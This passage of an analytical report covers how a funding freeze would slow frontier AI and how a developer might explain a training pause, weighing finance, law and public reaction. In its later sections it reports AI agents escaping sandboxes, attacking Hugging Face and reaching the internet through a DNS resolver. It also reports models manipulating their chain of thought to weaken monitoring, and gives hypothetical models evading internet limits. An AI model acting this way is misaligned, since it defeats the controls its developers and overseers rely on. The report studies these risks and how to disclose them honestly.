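A developer can also protect its research by serving fewer customers. Suppose a company lets the leases on some of its chips lapse, cutting its computing power from 100 units to 80.

| Use | Before the cut | After the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Serving customers and everything else | 80 | 55 | −31% |
| Total | 100 | 80 | −20% |

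The company could shift computing power to training by limiting free accounts, answering users more slowly or raising its prices. Its next model would then get more training than the last one, even though the company had a fifth less computing power overall.

But a company that moved chips to training would lose sales. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- or fourfold. In such a shortage, the chips moved to training would otherwise have served paying customers.

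Whether a company would accept that loss depends on why it is short of money. If customers have left, the chips that served them are idle, and using them for training costs little. If customers have stayed but lenders have stopped lending, the company needs its sales even more and may take chips from research instead, as *Finance and AI Timelines* predicted. A credit squeeze may therefore slow research more than a fall in demand that removes the same amount of money.

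Developers can also move computing power between research tasks. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that a company runs many experiments before the training run that produces a released model, including some on models it never releases. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing goes to training. On that assumption, the company could double training from 10 units to 20 by cutting experiments from 90 units to 80. This would help the next model but hold back later ones, which depend on what researchers learn from those experiments.

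A company can shift research computing to training only until training uses all of it. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a company's total research computing stopped growing, training that used a tenth of it could grow at that rate for about 17 months before using all of it. Epoch AI similarly thinks reallocation could sustain the fivefold trend for another one or two years.

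### How long an advance would take

Developers also get more from each chip by improving their algorithms and training data. Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If hardware grows by 2.5 times a year and efficiency by 3 times, effective compute grows by 7.5 times a year. The time needed for a tenfold gain is:

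months = 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(hardware growth × efficiency growth)

With these inputs, each tenfold step takes about 14 months. If hardware growth falls to 1.4 times a year, it takes about 19 months, five months longer.

Efficiency is harder to measure because studies have few models to work with and companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It also collects published estimates, whose central values are mostly between threefold and twentyfold a year.

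MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure, about sixtyfold. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured the yearly fall in the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability. This measure is a good guide to how fast a poorer company could catch up, but it is less useful for predicting when the leading company will reach new capabilities.

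The next table shows how many months a tenfold gain in effective compute takes before and after a spending freeze, using Epoch AI's range for efficiency. Before the freeze, hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Afterwards, spending is flat, and hardware grows by a factor of 1.49 a year only because chips improve. The last two columns assume that half or all of the efficiency gains depend on growth in computing power.

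| Efficiency growth before the freeze | No freeze | Freeze, efficiency unaffected | Freeze, half of gains need compute | Freeze, all gains need compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 17 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| 3 times a year | 14 | 18 | 23 | 32 |
| 10 times a year | 9 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 50 times a year | 6 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

After the freeze, hardware grows 1.49-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which is 44% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5). If all efficiency gains need compute, they slow by the same proportion, from tenfold a year to about 2.7-fold. Effective compute then grows about 4-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

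With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, a freeze would in the long run delay each tenfold step by less than two months if efficiency is unaffected, and by about 11 months if all the efficiency gains require compute. The delay would be smaller in the first years of a freeze because the installed stock would grow faster than 1.49 times a year, as the earlier table shows.

The calculation uses growth in chip sales because no developer can outgrow the chip supply forever. If it instead used the trend in training compute, which grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gain would take 7 months without a freeze. Slowing that growth from 5 times to 1.49 times a year would add about 3 months if efficiency gains were unaffected, and about 21 months if they depended entirely on compute.

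### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to work out which inventions were responsible for an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same score. The improvements they tested this way together gave less than a tenfold gain.

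They then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer was therefore more useful to developers who could afford larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated along the growth trend in computing power for notable models up to 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more text contributed a factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on the amount of computing used, and together they make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from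 companies using more chips to exploit a few old ideas. A spending freeze would then slow efficiency gains as well as hardware growth.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated very far, from experiments that used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations to around 10<sup>23</sup>, or 100,000 times as many. Epoch AI also points out that the experiments did not cover post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, and that the researchers took their estimate of the effect of better data from other studies. Epoch AI thinks better data explains many of the gains, partly because models had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

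Data could sustain progress if companies spent less on chips, but it is expensive too. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Companies short of money might cut spending on both.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, is a cheap way to get good training data. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed about 3% of the computing used to train that model. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so it helps developers that are behind more than it helps the leader.

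Whitfill and colleagues tested how much their result depends on assuming that chips alone limit research. They added human researchers to their model, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing by 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth then slowed time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so hiring more people would hardly make up for the missing chips.

In another test, they assumed that each increase in training compute would bring a smaller benefit than the last, and their forecast for agents that complete week-long tasks slipped by seven years instead of two. Under OpenAI's spending projections, agents that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies, compared with four years for agents that succeed half the time. The hardest and most reliable capabilities would be delayed the most because developers would reach them last,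 after years of slower growth.

Together, the studies suggest that a freeze would probably slow efficiency gains at least somewhat. They do not show that the gains would slow in full proportion, and the main reason to think they would not is progress through better data. The third and fourth columns of figures in the last table look more realistic than the second. At Epoch AI's best guess, they give a delay of perhaps five to eleven months per tenfold step.

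### AI systems that do research

All of these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research, but that is changing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If AI systems can replace researchers, a company with less money could still greatly increase its research.

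The agents need fewer chips each year to do the same work. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 77% more agent work than a year before. If efficiency kept improving at a similar rate, a company whose chip supply had stopped growing could still run far more automated researchers every year.

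Researchers disagree about how much those agents could achieve without more computing for experiments and training. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. Suppose a company has 100 units of training compute and algorithms that can use at most that much. If its agents invented algorithms that could use 1,000 units, its models would improve little until it bought more chips. In that case, automated research would make the company more dependent on investors.

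Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes the opposite view. It considers the objection that experiments need too many chips for AI to improve itself rapidly through software alone, and finds it unconvincing. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and is less confident in it than in its usual work.

The disagreement is partly about returns to research. If doubling the total research done to date more than doubles software efficiency, automated researchers can produce faster and faster progress without new hardware. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down. Epoch AI found estimates on both sides of that threshold. It leaned towards the view that compute would be a strong constraint, but gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

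A spending freeze that began well before AI could do most research might postpone that point by months or years, but if Forethought is right, one that began afterwards could have very little effect.

### What happened when earlier budgets tightened

Companies that lose funding sometimes do better research. Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, followed companies for five years after an activist hedge fund intervened. The companies tightened their spending on research and development but produced more patents, and other patents cited their work more often. The effect was stronger at companies with a wide range of research projects. Brav and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to moving money and staff between projects and partly to changes in the board's expertise.

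Investor pressure to spend less might not slow frontier AI. A developer might respond by dropping headsets, video tools or a failing research programme and putting its best people on the next language model. Meta kept developing Llama while it cut staff and capital spending in 2023.

The comparison is limited because activists choose their targets, and they may choose companies with an unusual amount of wasteful research to cut. Many inventions also need little equipment, so a company can lose part of its budget and still have more good ideas. But training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips at once, and choosing better projects can't replace all of them. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI progress, because a company can file many without building a more capable model.

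In a New York Times essay quoted by Low (2025), the economist Carl Frey argues that a deflating bubble may be what the industry needs, because companies would have to build models that do more with less. TelecomLive's *A bursting bubble would be great for AI*, which reprints part of the essay, compares this to people inventing energy-saving methods when energy is expensive.

DeepSeek's example gives Frey's argument some support, since the company came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months, using less training compute. But Epoch AI thinks distillation may have played a part, and DeepSeek was catching up with a model that already existed. Frontier developers also have strong reasons to save computing power even when money is plentiful, since a more efficient algorithm lets them train a better model with the same chips. For Frey to be right, scarcity would have to lead them to savings they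 would otherwise have missed.

Investment collapsed across the telecoms industry after share prices fell in 2000. Companies had laid large amounts of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI’s double bubble trouble* mentions Global Crossing, which built telecoms infrastructure in the 1990s and went bust. Its investors lost their money, but the cables remained. Internet traffic continued to grow, and companies that needed capacity could buy it cheaply.

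AI data centres would also outlast their first owners, but their chips age much faster than cable. A fibre network can carry traffic for decades, and its owner can increase capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Frontier AI has also relied on larger and larger training runs, whereas the internet did not need more cable every year to stay useful. The telecoms bust therefore suggests that people would keep using AI after a crash, but it is weaker evidence that the most capable models would keep improving at the same rate.

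### How large, long and widespread a cut would have to be

A one-off cut in spending would do little to slow frontier AI. If a developer ended up with 10% fewer chips than planned, and its computing power then grew at the old rate, it would fall about 12 days behind schedule, assuming hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency tenfold. The delay would be six weeks if all efficiency gains needed compute. With half the planned chips, the delay would be between two and a half and nine months. To slow AI for years, investors would have to reduce the growth rate of computing power and keep it low.

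Even if spending only stayed flat rather than falling, growth in new computing power would slow from 2.5 times a year to about 1.5 times. A modest reduction in planned spending growth would have much less effect. If companies increased spending by 50% a year instead of 68%, new computing power would still grow by more than 2.2 times a year.

Spending restraint would probably have to last at least two or three years to slow frontier AI. Deliveries already on the way would cover much of the first year, and developers could protect training for another year or two by taking chips from customers, experiments and weaker rivals. Meta's 2023 cut delayed its planned spending by only about a year.

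A later freeze might work faster, because OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20% of all AI computing grew a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 80% within five years. By then, other users would have few chips for them to rent, so a fall in total spending would affect them almost at once.

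Investors would also have to restrain nearly all the large buyers. If only one stopped ordering, its rivals could buy those chips instead, and would probably do so quickly while customers are waiting for capacity. In the spring of 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If investors forced a weaker developer to save money, a similar deal could give a stronger one more chips and speed up frontier development.

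New funders could undo even an industry-wide freeze. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, based on the third quarter of 2026. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $90 billion, or 11% of the $828 billion that the five biggest spenders planned for capital expenditure in 2026. A government, a wealthy parent company or a group of suppliers could provide that amount without funding the rest of the industry.

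Sustaining the growth would be much harder. Anthropic's spending has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both continued for one more year, the bill would be about $310 billion. Private backers would struggle to provide that without public markets, but a large government that saw AI as a matter of national security might provide it. Epoch AI notes that a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could also shorten construction times by spending much more upfront.

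JPMorgan forecasts that quarterly AI spending will be almost flat by the start of 2028. If spending stayed that flat until about 2030 across all the large buyers, it would come close to the necessary freeze. By then AI systems may be doing most of the research, and any slowdown would depend on whether they could keep improving algorithms without more chips.

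## Giving financial reasons for a pause made for safety

In autumn 2026, a developer could have both negative free cash flow and AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. If it stopped a training run because of the agents, it could plausibly tell investors it was saving money. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, gave safety as the reason, and do not appear to have lost much by it. Their pauses were short and partial, so they provide little evidence of how investors would react to a long one. But they weaken the argument that a company needs to disguise a safety pause as a financial decision, and giving investors a false reason is risky under American law.

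### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut the swarm down. Thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a walled-off testing environment, and hundreds had joined the attack, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. In late July the company began a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

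OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of the most serious kind of cyberattack in the company's risk framework. The largest planned training run stayed on hold. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did not reply when Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun.

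The announcement mentioned money only as a consequence of the safety measures. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, later said the company had shifted 5–10% of its computing resources from training to safety, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). On a computing budget of roughly $50 billion for the year, that would be $2.5–5 billion.

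The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, and decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then attacking its own system to look for others. By 23 October it had restarted training with internet access barred, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that day, describes the new offline environment and what the company's own models found when they tried to escape from it.

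OpenAI therefore published a reason, a condition and an account of how it had met the condition, but it also decided for itself whether the condition had been met. The September escape is a good reason to want someone else to make that decision.

Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a longer argument for slowing down, *An Alien Mind* (2026). He explains that OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. This method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and writes, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". He thinks the strongest argument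 against slowing down is that defenders need very capable models to protect computer systems from other people's AI.

The essay never mentions returns on capital. After publishing it, OpenAI would have found it hard to persuade anyone that a pause in training was purely a budget decision.

### How four audiences would take each reason

The table lists the likely reactions. The safety column is based on the events of 2026, but the finance column is more speculative because no frontier developer has announced a pause in training for lack of money.

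| Audience | Financial reason | Safety reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders and lenders | Welcome at a company that overspends, alarming at one that depends on new funding | Acceptable if the pause is short and sales keep growing |
| Rivals | A chance to take customers, staff and chips | The same chance, plus a warning to check their own systems |
| US government | Probably little objection, and perhaps an offer of money | Fear of losing to China, but some interest in the details |
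| Public | Confirms that AI was a bubble | Fits existing worries, though many suspect marketing |

Anthropic's share sale is the best evidence of how shareholders respond to safety concerns. At the start of September, the company revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In October it published a prospectus warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's record share sale still went ahead. The shares rose on their first day of trading, although US indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close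 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

Investors bought those shares after the pause, when they could see that it had done the business little harm. The prospectus was also milder than its most quoted lines suggest. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Critics quoted by Mills expect that pressure from public shareholders will bring the company's commercial aims into conflict with its safety commitments. Investors might react very differently to a company that proposed to stop for a year.

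OpenAI's customers also seem to have been patient. Its revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, which included the first pause. It released Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after announcing that pause, so customers got a better model while some of the research was paused.

A financial reason would probably please shareholders most at a company like Meta, whose shares jumped when it cut its capex forecast in 2023. Meta could easily have afforded the spending it gave up. Developers that burn cash have the most believable financial reason, but they also risk the most by giving it. If one says it can't afford its next model, a lender may wonder what else it can't afford. According to Mills, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and might cut off its access to computing power.

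Rivals gain from any pause, whatever its stated reason, because they can keep training. But a specific safety reason also lets them check their own systems for the same problem. After OpenAI described the escape through the DNS resolver, other developers could immediately test their own sandboxes for the same hole. If OpenAI had cited free cash flow instead, the announcement would not have alerted them to it.

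It is harder to tell whether a safety reason makes rivals slow down too. Anthropic's pause followed incidents with its own models, so OpenAI's example may not have influenced it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes Anthropic as saying that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", so a rival could publicly praise the pause while secretly continuing its training runs.

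The Trump administration is the hardest audience to persuade with a safety reason for a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that a pause was impossible because China would not join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Later that month, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though he had just agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

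The administration has previously punished a developer for setting limits. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump said in February he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute concerned how the government could use existing models, and there is no report of any penalty for the training pauses.

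A company that gives a financial reason for a pause might avoid an argument with Washington, but officials who think the pause would let China take the lead could offer the company a loan or a large contract to end it. The company would then have to refuse money it had said it needed, or admit that it had another reason for pausing.

Polls suggest that the American public would respond well to a safety reason for a pause. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Both polls predate the Hugging Face attack, which has probably increased concern. But the polls covered government rules and general feelings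 about AI, and someone who wants strict rules may still not believe a company that says its product is too dangerous to finish.

Many critics do not believe AI companies that cite safety as their reason. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, said technology companies have a long history of telling the public one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's opposition to mandatory audits. A company can answer this suspicion by showing what it gave up. Stopping a training run is more convincing than publishing another essay, if outsiders can confirm that the run stopped.

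Whether a safety reason is harder to defend than a financial one now depends on the audience. Safety is harder to defend to the Trump administration and probably easier to defend to the public. With shareholders, it depends on how long the pause lasts and whether there has been a visible incident. OpenAI and Anthropic could both point to real break-ins. A company that paused because of an internal forecast, before anything had gone wrong, would have a weaker case and might be more tempted to cite costs.

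### What each reason commits a company to

A company that pauses to save money has promised shareholders better returns. When borrowing becomes cheaper or sales improve, it has the same reason to resume. Nobody would expect it to show first that the model had become safer, and a shareholder could fairly complain if it stayed paused after its finances improved.

A company that gives a false financial reason for a safety pause will have trouble justifying the pause once its finances improve. Suppose it paused in January because a model kept escaping its sandbox, but said the cause was negative free cash flow. In October its cash flow turns positive and the model still escapes. The company can restart an unsafe run, invent another financial reason, or admit that it paused because of the escapes.

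A company that gives safety rather than finances as its reason for a pause has to say what went wrong and what would count as fixing it, and it will face questions if the same thing happens after it restarts. OpenAI accepted these questions in September, when it had to explain why its August improvements had not been enough. According to Condon, it also told reporters that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged, so it has made later pauses easier to announce.

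But companies can drop such commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with published goals that it would grade itself on, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In response to the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

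California law makes a written commitment somewhat firmer. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the framework included a condition for pausing, the developer would face a penalty under SB 53 for ignoring it, but not for ignoring a target for free cash flow.

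### American law on stated reasons

People who think directors must put shareholders' profits first usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). By 1916 the company had a surplus of about $112 million and had paid $41 million in special dividends over the previous few years. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, stopped these dividends to expand production and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares, sued.

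The company had a good business argument for cheaper cars, which would attract more buyers. But Ford said publicly that he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. The Michigan Supreme Court got the impression that he thought the company had made too much money. It held that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and upheld an order to pay about $19 million in dividends. But it refused to block a new plant, because judges are not business experts.

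A decision to halt a training run looks more like the plant in *Dodge* than the dividend. Directors can say that an accident might cost the company its customers, its insurance and its right to operate, all of which matter to shareholders. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. Directors would take a legal risk if they said that the company had earned enough and shareholders' interests no longer counted. *Dodge* is therefore a reason for boards to explain how safety protects the business, but it does not justify inventing a different motive.

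OpenAI and Anthropic have more protection than Ford had. Both Anthropic and the OpenAI company that paused are public benefit corporations. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) indicates OpenAI's status by using the company's full name. Anthropic's stated purpose includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios. Delaware law protects directors' decisions about how to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests, provided the decisions are informed, free of conflicts and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve them. To sue over the balance at a listed company, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders could easily meet the $2 million threshold, but they would have a hard time winning.

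#### False reasons

A company can make a false statement by misstating its reasons. *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991) arose from a merger that bought out a bank's minority shareholders at $42 a share. The directors recommended the price as "high" and "fair". Doris Sandberg, a minority shareholder, said they did not believe this and had backed the merger to keep their seats on the board. A jury decided that her shares had been worth $60 each.

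The US Supreme Court held that a statement of reasons can be false because it misstates why the directors acted or because it misstates the facts on which the reason rests. Directors who call a price high while knowing that the shares are worth much more do both. But the Court added that an insincere motive is not enough by itself. If the price had been high, Sandberg could not have won just by proving that the directors privately cared about their seats. She lost anyway, because the majority owner already had enough votes to approve the merger without her.

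This leaves some room for a company to give a financial reason that is not its real one. If a pause does save money, the statement is true about the facts and false only about the motive. But there is less room than there seems to be, because the company has also left out its safety reason.

#### Half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished silence from half-truths. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, demand for which was threatened by a new international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. The company did not discuss the limit with investors, and in February 2018 its share price fell by about 41% after it reported a drop in storage business. The Court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 (the main US rule against securities fraud) that covers misleading statements. A company does violate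 it by leaving out a fact if the omission makes something it said misleading. The Court compared this to a child who tells his parents he had dessert but doesn't mention that he ate the whole cake.

A company that pauses for safety but blames costs in its announcement leaves out the main reason. Investors will assume that the model works, that the company could restart the run if it had the money, and that the budget is the only obstacle. If the model has escaped from its sandbox, all three assumptions may be wrong.

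Saying nothing about a pause would be safer than giving a false explanation. OpenAI didn't disclose its first pause, which lasted two weeks, until it was over, and Anthropic also disclosed its pause afterwards. A listed company has less freedom to stay silent, because it has to publish regular results and its earlier forecasts may mention the new model. But a board that wants to keep a safety problem quiet for three weeks while engineers fix it doesn't need to give a false financial reason.

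To win damages under Rule 10b-5, investors must also show that executives knew the statement was misleading or were reckless about whether it was, that investors relied on it, and that its correction caused their loss. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies to OpenAI even though the company is not publicly traded.

#### Statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Such a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also have one of the listed causes, such as a model evading its developer's control. The law exempts statements that are reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. California's attorney general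 can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

An announcement that mentioned only money might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. But if a journalist asked whether the company had also found a safety problem and a spokesperson said no, that answer would be a false statement about risk, even if the company's financial claims were true.

Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state can keep these reports from the public, but a company that gave investors a financial reason for a pause might have filed a report that contradicts it. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers to the authorities.

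The newsletter The State of AI points out that safety disclosures in a prospectus also carry legal liability, which makes them riskier for a company than warnings in a blog post. A company that exaggerated a danger to disguise a failed training run could break the same rules as one that cited its budget to hide a danger.

### Why rivals should not agree on a financial reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to cut output in order to raise prices as illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had arranged to buy up surplus petrol that was pushing prices down. They said they were ending ruinous competition, but the Supreme Court held that this was no defence.

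Suppose the heads of two AI developers agreed that each would cancel a training run because spending was too high. Each would save money only if the other kept its word, and customers would have fewer new models to choose from. The executives' own explanation would give a prosecutor nearly all the evidence needed for an antitrust case. Customers could also sue for three times what they had been overcharged, so $2 billion in overcharges could lead to a $6 billion claim.

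Companies can break competition rules without meeting. In 2004 Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told analysts on a call that it would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission charged it with inviting the rival to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. An AI executive who said on a results call, "we will slow our spending if others do," would take a similar risk.

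A safety reason does not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Courts would be more likely to uphold a narrow technical agreement, such as a common test for escapes, than a joint promise to train less, because they often weigh the benefits of shared safety standards against their effect on competition.

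This is presumably why Anthropic, in the statement Nolan quoted, asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Companies can jointly ask the government for new rules, as their employees did in the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, without breaking antitrust law, and Congress could exempt an agreed pause from that law. Congress seems more likely to do that to prevent a catastrophe than to protect profit margins.

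Companies can still reach the same decision separately. If a rise in the cost of capital makes expansion unprofitable for everyone, as in the earlier example of companies A and B, each can hold back without breaking the law. They run into legal trouble when they make promises to each other.

### Three announcements for one pause

A hypothetical listed AI developer is worth $300 billion and expects free cash flow of −$3 billion over the next year. During a test, its newest model gets round the limits on its internet access, and the board halts the training run for six months. The company must pay $2 billion for computing power during those months whether or not it trains anything, so whether the pause saves money depends on what the company does with the chips.

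| Effect on cash over the year, in billions of dollars | Chips stand idle | Chips serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| Data, contractors and other costs avoided | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Extra sales from the freed chips | 0 | +2.5 |
| Sales lost because the new model is late | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total effect of the pause | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| Free cash flow after the pause | −4.2 | −1.7 |

If the chips stand idle, a financial reason for the pause is false, because the pause makes the cash problem worse. But if the company can sell the computing power to existing customers, the pause does help cash flow, at least this year. Many developers could probably have done this in late 2026, when customers were waiting for capacity.

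Assume from here on that the chips serve customers. The company's lawyers draft three announcements.

Finance only:

> We have halted our current training run to bring spending closer to our cash flow. We will use the computing power to serve customers, and will review the decision with our annual results.

Safety only:

> We have halted our current training run because the model got around limits on its internet access during a test. We will resume when we have fixed the fault and outside testers have tried and failed to reproduce it.

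Both:

> We have halted our current training run because the model got round limits on its internet access during a test. We will resume when we have fixed the fault and outside testers have been unable to reproduce it. Until then, we will use the computing power to serve customers. We expect this to add about $2.8 billion to cash flow over six months, and we expect the later launch to cost about $1.5 billion over the following six months. We would have halted the run even without the saving.

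| Test | Finance only | Safety only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | The saving is real, but the reason is false or badly incomplete | Yes | Yes, if the last sentence is |
| Legal exposure | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| First reaction of investors | Relief about cash, doubt about growth | Concern about the delay and the fault | Concern, with figures to limit it |
| If the board's minutes leak | A second shock and probably lawsuits | Little change | Little change |

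The version that gives only financial reasons is the weakest legally, even though the pause does save money. Under *Virginia Bankshares*, the company could argue that it had told the truth about its cash. Under *Macquarie*, investors could reply that the statement was misleading because it left out the escape. They would have strong evidence if the minutes showed that the board had spent two hours discussing the escape and five minutes discussing cash.

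If investors bought $10 billion of shares between the announcement and the leak, and the price fell 6% when the truth came out, they could claim up to $600 million, less any part of the fall that had other causes. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so shareholder lawsuits may do more than the state to deter companies from giving a false financial reason.

The safety-only version still carries risks. If the company had recently told customers that its sandbox was secure, they and the shareholders would compare the two statements. This version could also mislead by understating the fault. And it leaves analysts to guess how the pause affects sales. If the company has already published a forecast that includes the new model, the company would have to correct that forecast separately.

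The third version answers the analysts' questions, but its last sentence must be accurate. If the finance chief had spent months pressing to move chips to customers, and two directors voted for the halt only because of the money, the company should replace that sentence with something like "the saving also contributed to our decision". Lawyers might prefer to leave out the figures in case they turn out wrong. The legal risk is smaller than it looks, because American law gives some protection to forecasts that a listed company labels as such and accompanies with specific warnings.

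Any estimate of how far the shares would fall is a guess. Investors might dislike the safety-only version most on the first day, because it announces both a fault and an unexplained delay. Over a few months, they would probably suffer most from the finance-only version if the real reason came out. They would then have to consider what other problems the company had described as budget decisions.

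### The best case for the financial wording

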